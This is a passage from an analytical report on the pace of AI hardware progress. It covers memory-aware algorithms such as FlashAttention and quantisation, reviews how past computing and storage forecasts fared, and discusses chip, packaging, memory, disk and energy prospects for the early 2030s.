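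Ho and colleagues' figure of 2.8-fold a year is therefore best understood as how fast efficiency improved while computation was also growing very fast. If computation had stopped growing in 2012, efficiency would probably have improved more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

### Algorithms designed around slow memory

Some algorithms exist because one part of the hardware improved more slowly than the rest. They can save a lot of time without reducing the number of operations, so the estimates above don't include these savings.

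FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, is an example. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention unit in a language model produces a table of 67 million scores, one for each pair of tokens. At 16 bits per score, the table takes up 134 MB, too much for the H100's 50 MB cache. The older method writes the table to main memory, reads it back to convert the scores into proportions, writes those out and reads them again to combine the tokens, moving about 8 bytes per score in total. If each token is represented by a list of 128 numbers, the arithmetic takes 512 operations per score, or 64 per byte. An H100 has to do about 300 operations per byte to reach its full arithmetic speed, so the older method can reach at most 21% of that speed.

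FlashAttention divides the table into small blocks, finishes each block on the chip and keeps only running totals. The full table never goes to main memory, and the answer is the same apart from rounding. In this example, the attention step could run up to 4.7 times as fast. But as Gundlach and colleagues note, the number of operations stays about the same, so a measure based on FLOP shows no progress. By the same rough calculation, the method would have been of little use on the P100 of 2016, which needed only 29 operations per byte. It became valuable after tensor cores made arithmetic much faster than memory.

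Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, is harder to classify as an improvement in algorithms or hardware. Converting the weights from 16 bits to NVFP4, at 4.5 bits each, can make a single user's reply up to 3.6 times as fast. Older chips without 4-bit arithmetic can also gain from this through software alone, by expanding each weight to 16 bits after reading it. With many users at once, the full gain requires a chip that can calculate with 4-bit numbers.

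In his account of NVIDIA's progress, Dally counts shorter number formats as a 16-fold hardware gain. Hernandez and Brown leave them out of their 44-fold gain for algorithms, so multiplying the two figures doesn't count the formats twice. Multiplying Dally's figure by an algorithmic estimate based on the price of using a model would count them twice, unless the estimate corrected for the hardware gain from those formats.

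Smaller attention caches ease shortages of both memory capacity and bandwidth. In the original transformer, every attention unit stores its own results for each earlier token. In 2019 Noam Shazeer of Google proposed multi-query attention, in which all the units in a layer share one set of results. Llama 3 70B uses a compromise in which the 64 units in each layer share eight sets. The next table shows the calculated effect of each choice for that model on the server of eight H100s from the earlier memory example.

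| Sets of stored results per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (no sharing) | 2.6 MB | 262 GB | 1 |
| 8 (as in Llama 3 70B) | 0.33 MB | 33 GB | 15 |
| 1 (multi-query attention) | 0.04 MB | 4 GB | about 120 |

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* rates multi-query attention as giving no training gain (1×), compared with 10–50× for the transformer at large scale. But for a company that serves long conversations, multi-query attention can save more hardware than several generations of better memory. The memory capacity and bandwidth of the fastest GPUs have grown 29% a year, a rate at which an eightfold increase takes about eight years.

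Sharing a single set can make a model less accurate, so many developers chose a compromise like Llama's. DeepSeek developed another, multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the results and expands it when needed. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but its cache uses about 0.07 MB per token, roughly a fifth as much.

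## How well did past hardware forecasts do?

Some well-known hardware forecasts were too pessimistic, but more were too optimistic. Forecasts for clock speed and disk density failed when those technologies reached physical limits. Forecasts of the cost of computation had a better chance of being right, because a new kind of chip could replace an old one that had stopped improving. Even so, they range from about right to 300 times too optimistic, depending largely on what counts as computation.

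### The price of a brain's worth of computing

In 1997 Moravec estimated when a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost $1,000. He started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He then extended his price trend and concluded that such machines would arrive in the 2020s. AI programs typically had 500 MIPS in 1998, so speed had to double every 15 months to reach 100 million MIPS by 2020, or every 21 months to reach it by 2029.

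In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted speed per $1,000 for 49 machines. Before 1950, it doubled every three years. By 2001, it was doubling every year, and he expected growth to keep accelerating. *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, quotes his predictions that $1,000 would buy the capability of one human brain in 2023 and that one cent would buy it in 2037. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Reaching that speed from 500 MIPS by 2023 takes 24 doublings, or about one a year for 25 years.

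Grace (2015) converted Moravec's target into about 30 trillion FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to earlier computers. The next table compares both targets with the peak speed that $1,000 buys, counting only the price of the chip. The RTX 3080 is a gaming card that NVIDIA launched at $699 in 2020, and the other prices are for 2025.

| Chip | Operations counted | Trillion per second for $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's target | Compared with Kurzweil's target |
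|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 32-bit | 43 | 1.4× | 0.4% |
| H100 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 2.6 | 0.09× | 0.03% |
| H100 | 16-bit | 38 | 1.3× | 0.4% |
| GB300 | 16-bit | 60 | 2× | 0.6% |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 357 | 12× | 3.6% |

On GPUs, Moravec's forecast for speed came true on time, but Kurzweil's did not. In 2023, an H100 at $30,000 did 33 trillion 16-bit operations per second for every $1,000, about 1/300 of what Kurzweil forecast. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by a little over 40%. If performance per dollar grows 40% a year, closing a 300-fold gap takes 17 years.

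The two results differ mainly because Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is more than 300 times Moravec's, and we can't tell from chip prices which is closer. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates were higher still, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s depending on how much biological detail a simulation needs. They expected a $1 million machine to reach the lowest of these in 2019 if supercomputer prices kept falling at their usual rate, or in 2042 if ordinary computer prices did. The 2019 date was far too early. At the price of Summit, one of the leading supercomputers that year, $1 million bought about 0.1% of the target in 64-bit operations, the usual measure for supercomputers, and about 2% in 16-bit operations.

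Moravec's forecast also succeeds only if GPUs count. He wrote about general-purpose computers, and he rated Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for other work. A modern 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5 GHz and completes four instructions per cycle on each core would reach 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of his target. By 2009 Moravec thought prices were falling more slowly, and he said closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown. She found that his original curve implied a price of $1 per billion FLOP/s in 2015, while her estimate was $3. Two years later, her organisation gave the same $3 as the price for top supercomputers and found GPUs substantially cheaper.

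No chip met his forecast for memory. He estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and observed that computers had always come with roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS. In 2025, $1,000 spent on H100s bought about 3 GB of accelerator memory. Even on hard disks, 100 terabytes cost about $1,500.

Grace also questioned the $1,000 threshold. A machine that could replace a worker earning $50 an hour for three years would be worth about $1 million, so companies should want one long before its price falls to $1,000. With a $1 million threshold, the same price curve gives a date more than ten years earlier.

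### Intel's 10 GHz processor

In August 2001 Intel's Paul Otellini demonstrated a Pentium 4 running at 3.5 GHz and said the design should reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* estimated 8–10 GHz within five years, assuming the new design could speed up as much as earlier ones had. Intel's previous design had gone from 150 MHz in 1995 to 1,000 MHz in 2000. Multiplying the first Pentium 4's 1,500 MHz by the same factor gives exactly 10 GHz.

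Intel planned to launch Tejas, its successor to the Pentium 4, at 7 GHz or more, according to TechSpot. Intel shelved it on May 7, 2004, as TweakTown reports, and the Pentium 4 never went beyond 3.8 GHz. bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* attributes this to heat from the very long pipeline, a design that splits each instruction into many short steps so that the clock can run faster.

AnandTech's estimate also assumed a supply voltage of 0.85 volts. Voltages stopped falling when Dennard scaling ended, before they reached that level. At the same clock speed, a chip uses twice as much power at 1.2 volts as at 0.85 volts.

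Some people at Intel foresaw the problem. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, warned of "fundamental power limitations" the same year Otellini spoke of 10 GHz. Gelsinger still expected Moore's law to continue for another decade, and it did.

### Kryder's 40 TB drive

Kryder made an earlier forecast in the 2005 Scientific American profile that named his law. Seagate had just begun shipping disks with 110 gigabits per square inch, and he expected a terabit per square inch in about six years, which required density to grow 44% a year. It grew 25% a year, and the industry took ten years to reach a terabit. He also predicted that the average American would soon use 10 to 20 disk drives, and that small disks would replace flash in phones and cameras, but flash replaced the small disks.

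The better-known forecast is from 2009, when Kryder and his student Chang Soo Kim at Carnegie Mellon University asked which technology might replace the hard disk by 2020. *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) assumed that disk density would keep growing about 40% a year. According to its abstract, this would lead to a two-platter, 2.5-inch drive that stores about 40 TB and costs about $40.

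Later reports on the paper give different figures. PhysOrg's *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) gives "more than 14 TB" for the same $40, while The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* gives 40 TB and attributes the figure to PhysOrg. The PhysOrg article calls a 500 GB drive typical for 2009. At 40% growth a year, that capacity would reach 14.5 TB in ten years, whereas even a 1 TB drive would take 11 years to reach 40 TB. The 14 TB figure therefore fits the drives of 2009 better, but the paper's abstract gives 40 TB.

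Both capacity forecasts were much too high. In 2020 the densest 2.5-inch platters held about 1 TB, so a two-platter drive held 2 TB, a twentieth of the larger forecast and a seventh of the smaller one. Capacity per platter had grown about 12% a year. The newest data-centre drives stored about as much per unit area, with 2 TB on 3.5-inch platters that have about twice the area, according to Trendfocus' *New Urgency for More Disks-Per-Drive Needed in Nearline HDDs?* (2020). The shortfall therefore can't be explained by a lack of interest in small disks as laptop makers moved to flash. The price forecast was too low, since Kryder and Kim's figures imply $1 per terabyte and the industry average was about $30, an estimate worked back from the 2025 average at the recent rate of decline.

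Floods in Thailand damaged disk factories in 2011, but DSHR's Blog (2016) dates the slowdown to 2010. By 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. The main causes were the thermal limit on magnetic grains and the long delay in heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Laboratory results were a poor guide to when products would arrive. DSHR's Blog (2025) notes that engineers first demonstrated the density of 2025's disks in 2012.

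Kryder and Kim's work led to two other predictions that can be checked. Kryder told PhysOrg that disks would still be considerably cheaper per terabyte than any alternative in 2020, and they were. According to the PhysOrg article, flash would reach technical limits before 2020 and stop scaling, but manufacturers got around those limits by stacking cells in layers, and density is still growing.

### Forecasts of growth rates

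Katja Grace (2017) found that the price of computing was falling more slowly than usual. A tenfold drop had been taking about four years, but now took about twelve. At the old rate, computing would become a thousand times cheaper in twelve years, rather than ten times cheaper.

The full investigation, AI Impacts (2017), used two sources. Peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia gave a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, and archived lists of the best-value GPUs on the testing site Passmark gave one every 12 years. AI Impacts (2017) warns that its errors probably lean towards believable results, because unbelievable ones prompted another search for mistakes.

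Grace was right that progress was slower than one tenfold improvement every four years, but she probably overstated the slowdown. Epoch AI's larger dataset for 2006–2021 shows a tenfold improvement every 8.2 years. Most later studies that keep the number format fixed find growth of 30% to 45% a year, or a tenfold improvement every six to nine years. Grace, like Bergal, looked at the best-value chips, which may explain part of the gap between her estimate and the later ones.

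In her 2020 forecast of advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that computation per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. According to Epoch AI, she chose a rate between the one- to two-year doubling of Moore's law before the mid-2000s and the three- to four-year doubling of 2008–2018. In 2022, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years, almost the same as hers, but its data mostly cover years before her forecast.

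Since then, Cotra's forecast has proved too optimistic for training in 16-bit numbers and too pessimistic for work that can use 4-bit ones. Between an H100 at its 2023 price and a GB300 in late 2025, 16-bit speed per dollar rose 1.8-fold, or a doubling every 3.2 years. In each chip's shortest format, it rose 5.4-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Epoch AI's average for all AI chips sold, which multiplies operations by bits, doubled every 1.7 years.

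Later in 2022, Epoch AI projected when GPUs would run into physical limits. It modelled speed from transistor size and the number of cores, and assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at about the size of an atom. Progress would then end between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Those dates haven't arrived yet, but NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card, from 2025, has already reached the bottom of the speed range, at about 105 trillion. The projection doesn't cover 16-bit arithmetic, in which the B200's tensor cores exceed the top of the range at 2,250 trillion operations per second.

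### The results

| Forecast | Method | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1997: 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s | Extended the price trend | Reached on GPUs around 2020, about 300 times short on CPUs | About right on GPUs |
| Moravec, 1997: 100 TB of memory for the same machine | Constant ratio of memory to speed | About 3 GB of accelerator memory for $1,000 in 2025 | Far too optimistic |
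| Kurzweil, 2001–2005: 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | Extended an accelerating trend | About 300 times short at 16 bits | Too optimistic |
| Kurzweil, 2001: Moore's law ends by 2019 | Atomic size limit | Transistors still shrinking slowly in 2026 | Too pessimistic |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million by 2019 | Extended supercomputer prices | About 0.1% of the target at 64 bits, 2% at 16 bits | Too optimistic |
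| Intel, 2001: Pentium 4 reaches 10 GHz | Expected the design to keep scaling | 3.8 GHz | 2.6 times too high |
| Kryder, 2005: a terabit per square inch in about 2011 | Expected new recording methods | Reached in 2015 | Four years early |
| Kryder and Kim, 2009: 40 TB on two small platters in 2020 | 40% growth a year | 2 TB | 20 times too high |
| PhysOrg on Kryder and Kim, 2009: flash stops scaling before 2020 | Technical limits of flash | Density still growing | Too pessimistic |
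| Grace, 2017: prices now fall tenfold in about 12 years | Measured the recent trend | Six to nine years in most later studies | Too pessimistic |
| Cotra, 2020: performance per dollar doubles in 2.5 years | Chose between two past rates | 1.1 to 3.2 years, depending on the format | About right |
| Epoch AI, 2022: GPU progress ends in 2027–2035 | Physical limit on transistors | Not yet due | Open |

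Grace's entry is a measurement that others could use as a forecast, and she called it tentative herself.

Of the eleven forecasts with a known outcome, six were too optimistic, three were too pessimistic and two were about right. Most of the optimistic ones extended a trend that then slowed. DSHR's Blog (2020) explains this with the S-curve, in which progress is fast in the middle of a technology's life, then gets slower and more expensive as the physical limit approaches. Forecasts that extend the fast part will therefore be too optimistic.

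The pessimists about Moore's law and flash identified real obstacles but didn't foresee how engineers would get around them. Moravec describes earlier warnings of this kind. In the mid-1970s engineers said that chips with 3-micrometre features were close to their limits, but progress then sped up. In 1996 magazine and newspaper writers worried that heat and electrons tunnelling out of transistors might end progress within a decade. Moravec dismissed these warnings, but about eight years later heat and leakage did stop clock speeds from rising. He expected components based on quantum effects to take over, but instead chipmakers added cores and AI researchers turned to GPUs.

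### Broad and narrow trends

Kurzweil argued that forecasters should track speed per dollar, because it reflects better chip design as well as smaller transistors. The next table compares growth rates before and after each trend slowed, to help test whether trends in broad measures last longer. The last column shows the later value of b, the exponent in the growth formula, divided by the earlier one.

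| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Share of pace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 26% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Disk density | 40% | 8.5% | 24% |
| Disk capacity per dollar | 39% | 15% | 42% |
| Computation per dollar | 78% | about 40% | 58% |

Forecasts of both cost measures were more accurate than forecasts of the technical measures, because disk makers could add platters when density stalled and buyers of computation could switch from CPUs to GPUs.

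But the comparison favours computation per dollar because the definition of computation changed, from instructions on a CPU to 32-bit operations on a GPU and then to shorter formats. Anyone who needed a program to run faster on a single core got little from the later growth. Kurzweil's forecast also used a broad measure, but it was still wrong because he assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

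Moore's 1975 forecast is the clearest counterexample. It covered only the number of transistors on a chip, a very narrow measure, yet it held for decades. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000 and the H100 had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every two years. Part of the increase came from larger chips, as the H100 has almost four times the Pentium 4's area.

A dozen forecasts are too few to give a reliable error rate, and they aren't independent. Kryder was involved in three of them, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's price curves share data. Several also date from the decade around 2005, when clock speeds and disk density hit their limits, so the sample probably makes extrapolation look worse than it usually is.

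Famous forecasts are not a random sample either. People remember bold predictions and spectacular failures, but accurate company plans attract little attention and rarely appear in lists of past predictions. For example, Yu (1996) wrote in *The Future of Microprocessors* that his team at Intel had been predicting processor trends for about ten years and had mostly been "close to the mark", though this is his own assessment.

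## What does the record suggest about the early 2030s?

AI chips will probably keep giving more computation per dollar through the early 2030s, but more slowly than the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023–2025. After five years, a dollar would buy about seven times as much computation at 49% a year, or about three times as much at 25%. Manufacturers have announced denser transistors, much larger packages, optical links, and disks of about 100 TB for the years up to 2031, but several of these plans would make machines bigger without making computation much cheaper.

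### Denser transistors

NVIDIA's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The next process, N2, went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. N2 is TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon, which reduces current leakage. The table lists the processes TSMC plans after N2. The A14 figures come from TSMC's announcement, A13 from TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, A12 from TSMC (2026), and N2U from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*.

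| Process | Planned production | Promised improvement |
|---|---|---|
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% faster, or 8–10% less power, than an earlier version of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | Up to 15% faster, or up to 30% less power, than N2, and over 20% denser |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% smaller than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with the power wires on the back of the chip |

A13 would fit about 1.2/0.94 = 1.28 times as much logic into the same area as N2, roughly four years later. At that pace, density would double every 11 years, whereas it doubled every 3.3 years between the P100 and Rubin. TSMC promises a density gain of "more than" 20% for A14, so the real figure may be somewhat better. The power saving is worth more to AI companies. A 30% cut at the same speed would allow 1.43 times as much computation per watt.

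Plans also slip. TSMC has moved A16, another process with power wires on the back, from late 2026 to 2027 on its chart, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). But Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC vice-president B. Z. Tien still expected production in the second half of 2026. The two dates may describe different stages of production.

Shrinking transistors further will be hard. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2022 industry roadmap that projected the distance between neighbouring gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit on a chip. High-NA lithography, which prints finer details, could help, but TSMC has no plans to use it through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC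 unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). High-NA machines are very expensive, and the largest chip they can print in one exposure is half the usual maximum size.

### Larger packages

If chips can't get much denser, manufacturers can put more of them side by side. TSMC's CoWoS packaging mounts processors and HBM on a shared base, which TSMC measures in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 860 square millimetres. TSMC already makes bases of 5.5 reticles, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that more than 98% of them work.

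TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about 10 processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM. For 2029, it plans a version with 24 stacks, as well as SoW-X, which uses most of a silicon wafer as the base. SoW-X would measure 40 reticles, according to t.media, and could hold 64 stacks.

Rubin has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The 14-reticle package would therefore have five times as much processor silicon but only 2.5 times as many stacks. Unless each stack became twice as fast, the processors would have to do even more operations per byte to be fully used, so the package would suit training better than long chatbot conversations.

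Heat is another limit. Rubin draws roughly 900 watts per die, so ten such dies would draw about 9 kilowatts. If a new process cut power by 30%, cooling would still have to remove about 6.3 kilowatts from a square 11 centimetres on a side. TSMC also plans to stack A14 dies by 2029. Stacking shortens the wires between dies, but heat from one die then has to pass through another.

Adding dies doesn't lower the cost per operation, so the main advantage of a larger package is that moving data between neighbouring dies takes less time and energy than sending it to another server.

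### Number formats below four bits

Number formats can be halved twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. Very short formats need shared scale factors, which add half a bit per number in NVFP4. With the same factors, each number would shrink from 4.5 bits to 2.5 and then to 1.5, so moving from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers would cut memory traffic to a third rather than a quarter.

A 2-bit number has only four possible values, which is probably too few for most of the numbers in a network. Microsoft researchers have trained small models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, but they kept the intermediate results at 8 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that shorter formats can keep producing gains.

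But many users have yet to benefit from FP4. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an article on NVIDIA's research site, says that FP4 was usable only for storage until recently, but is now good enough for training, answering questions and generating video at close to 16-bit accuracy. As companies switch from longer formats, they will get more from chips they already own.

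Training may gain less from low-precision formats than the peak speeds suggest. Lockwood's *Low precision training* cites an NVIDIA estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 in FP8 was only 38% faster than in a 16-bit format, although the chip's peak speed doubles. By Amdahl's law, a 38% gain would result if 55% of the work ran twice as fast and the rest stayed the same. Running that 55% in FP4, four times as fast as at 16 bits, would make the whole job 1.7 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the job would be only 2.2 times as fast.

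### HBM4 and optical links

Rubin's HBM4 moves 19.2 TB/s, 2.4 times as much as the B200's memory two years earlier, but its capacity of 288 GB is the same as the GB300's. This may explain why chip designers disagree with the more hopeful accounts of memory. StationLM's *Reiner Pope* quotes Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, as saying that HBM is "not getting hugely better" while discussing long conversations in an interview with Patel. MatX competes with NVIDIA, so Pope also has a reason to stress the weak point of current GPUs.

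The cost of memory could hold back performance per dollar even if processors improve quickly. HBM made up 63% of what companies spent on accelerator parts in late 2025. If every other part cost half as much, a chip with the same memory would cost only 18.5% less to make. The shortage of 2026 has raised memory costs further, and new memory factories take years to build. A glut could later bring prices down quickly, as has often happened with DRAM.

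The links between chips have more room to improve. Optical fibre can carry signals much farther than the metre or two that copper cables allow. Current optical modules usually sit at the edge of a circuit board, so the signal must first cross the board as electricity. Co-packaged optics put the converter between electricity and light beside the chip. TSMC plans to start production in 2026 and promises twice the power efficiency and 90% less delay, according to Focus Taiwan.

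A 90% cut would apply only to the optical part of each exchange's delay, because software and network switches add delay too. If better links halved the total delay in the earlier example of 72 B200s, from 10 microseconds per exchange to 5, a single user's reply would speed up from about 540 to 960 tokens per second, even without faster arithmetic or memory.

### Disks of 100 TB

All three remaining disk makers expect heat-assisted recording (HAMR) to take them to about 100 TB. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* gives their plans:

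| | Top drive in 2026 | Next steps | Around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 44 TB, with HAMR | 50 TB in 2028 | 60 TB by 2029–2030, over 80 TB in 2031 |
| Western Digital | 40 TB, without HAMR | 44 TB with HAMR in 2027, 60 TB in 2028–2029 | About 100 TB in 2029–2030 |
| Toshiba | Samples of 30–34 TB | About 40 TB in 2027 | Larger HAMR drives |

Most of these capacities depend on shingled recording, in which tracks overlap like roof tiles. This fits more tracks on a platter, but changing one track means rewriting its neighbours.

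Western Digital's plan requires capacity per drive to grow about 26% a year from 2026 to 2030. Using 14 platters instead of 11 would provide some of that growth, but capacity per platter would still have to grow 18% a year, twice as fast as disk density grew between 2012 and 2025. Seagate's plan requires only 13% a year per drive, even though Seagate has much more experience with HAMR. Seagate expects the total capacity it ships to grow much faster, at 25% a year, so customers would have to move quickly from its smaller drives to its largest ones.

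There is reason to be cautious about Seagate's dates as well. Starting around 2016, it promised every year that large-scale HAMR production would come the following year. The 50 TB drive it once planned for 2026 is now two years late. Besides the problem of small grains, Seagate lists smaller read sensors as an obstacle to higher density, because they pick up more magnetic noise from heat. The last step to 100 TB relies on platters with more orderly grains, which nobody yet makes cheaply.

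At the speed of current drives, reading a full 100 TB disk would take more than four days. Western Digital is therefore working on drives that use several heads at once and plans to increase bandwidth up to eightfold, which would cut the time to about 13 hours.

### The minimum energy for an operation

In a 2023 paper, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient ordinary digital chips could become. They started from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit releases at least k_BT·ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor that switched with so little energy would make constant errors, because random heat could flip it, just as it flips a small magnetic grain. A reliable transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times as much energy.

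An operation takes many switches, and each switch also charges a piece of wire. The paper therefore adds two terms:

energy per operation = Q·N + c·L·N·V²

| Quantity | Range assumed for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| c, capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
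| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of N comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any time. The highest allows for control circuits and other overhead. In the middle of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the limit. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the range is roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

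Rubin does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the H100, and the central estimate of the efficiency limit is 130 times higher than Rubin's level. If efficiency doubles every three years, as it did for ordinary GPU cores, chips would reach that estimate in the late 2040s. They wouldn't reach even the low end of the range until about 2040, so this limit is unlikely to stop progress in the early 2030s.

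Memory could become the bigger energy problem long before then. The calculation covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, while reading DRAM takes about 5 picojoules per bit by the paper's figures. Fetching a 4.5-bit weight therefore takes about 22.5 picojoules. If 300 users share each fetch and each user needs two operations, the fetch still uses about 0.04 picojoules per operation, roughly 175 times as much as the arithmetic would need at the limit.

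The estimate also excludes alternatives such as optical links, analog circuits, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, which recovers some of the energy that a transistor normally turns into heat. None has yet replaced ordinary digital arithmetic in large AI systems, though optical links are close to replacing electrical links for communication.

### Are GPU gains nearly used up?

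Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that their performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that designers have since relied on features that can be added only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, circuits that copy data while the cores keep calculating, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

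Dettmers's physical argument is a version of the memory wall that focuses on distance. A bigger memory is slower because it lies farther from the arithmetic units. He also draws on his own research into short number formats, which led him to conclude that using fewer than 4 bits saves memory but reduces accuracy or speed.

His dates don't fit NVIDIA's history very well. NVIDIA introduced 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, so half of his list came before the supposed peak. Performance per dollar also kept rising afterwards. At 16 bits, it rose 1.8-fold from the H100 in 2023 to the GB300 in late 2025.

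His general point about one-time gains is stronger. 16-bit speed per dollar rose 22-fold from the P100 to the GB300, but without the 4.1-fold step from tensor cores it would have risen only about 5.4-fold, or 20% a year. Rubin's 16-bit speed per watt also appears to be no better than the B200's.

Dan Fu, who leads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes low-level GPU programs, replied a few days later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of the hardware's peak speed, and that chips running trained models to answer questions often reach less than 10%. Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older hardware and had not yet used clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

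The utilisation figures are Fu's best evidence, and NVIDIA's own measurements agree with them. But higher utilisation is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 50% over five years would increase the computation delivered per dollar by 20% a year, and little further gain would remain after that. Utilisation will be harder to raise on chips that run trained models, because they spend much of their idle time waiting for data from memory.

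Fu is probably right about the lag. Developers have typically trained frontier models on leading chips for almost four years after their release, so they could still be using Blackwell chips for this in 2028. That would let AI keep improving for several years even if Dettmers were right about new GPUs.

The two men debated their essays in January 2026. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, 2026) summarises the discussion, which ended with more varied hardware and smaller, specialised models as developments to watch that year. Both are ways around the limits of the general-purpose GPU.

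NVIDIA's claims go much further than Fu's. According to Sequoia Capital, which published an interview with NVIDIA's chief technology officer Michael Kagan, the company improves whole AI systems about tenfold every year. Early tests of Rubin racks showed a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt, and Epoch AI expects Rubin to increase each GPU's capacity for agents 2.2-fold. Both gains fall short of NVIDIA's claimed rate, but they are too large to fit Dettmers's claim that meaningful improvement has ended, although much of Rubin's advantage comes from faster memory and 4-bit arithmetic.

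### Can AI speed up chip design?

AI tools have produced clearer gains in the programs that run on chips than in the chips themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. It sped up a matrix-multiplication program used to train Gemini by 23%, but this shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the program had taken about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, but Google did not say that this made the whole chip noticeably faster or cheaper.

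By January 2026, Fu thought that AI agents could help write even the most difficult GPU programs with expert guidance. This supports his argument about unused capacity, because these programs determine how much of a chip's peak speed users get.

The best-known tool for physical design is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to place large blocks of circuits. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods did as well or better in its tests. Google objected that the group had not trained the system on other chips first and had given it too little computing power. Such tools are hard to judge when outsiders can't repeat the work on real products.

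NVIDIA's release dates show no clear effect from AI agents so far. The A100, H100, B200 and Rubin came out two years apart. But engineers designed all four mostly before capable agents existed, so the first test will be chips that go on sale around 2028.

Faster design would also shorten only part of the process. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and 12 months to manufacture, test and package. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall from 30 months to 21. More frequent releases would let NVIDIA adopt new ideas sooner, but TSMC would still introduce new manufacturing processes on its own schedule. Dettmers similarly argues that even a superintelligent AI would not speed up the development, manufacturing and testing of HBM.

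### Electricity

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of AI chips. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 running at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If performance per dollar rose sevenfold and performance per watt only threefold, electricity would grow from 10% of the chip's price to about 24%. This would slow the fall in total costs only slightly.

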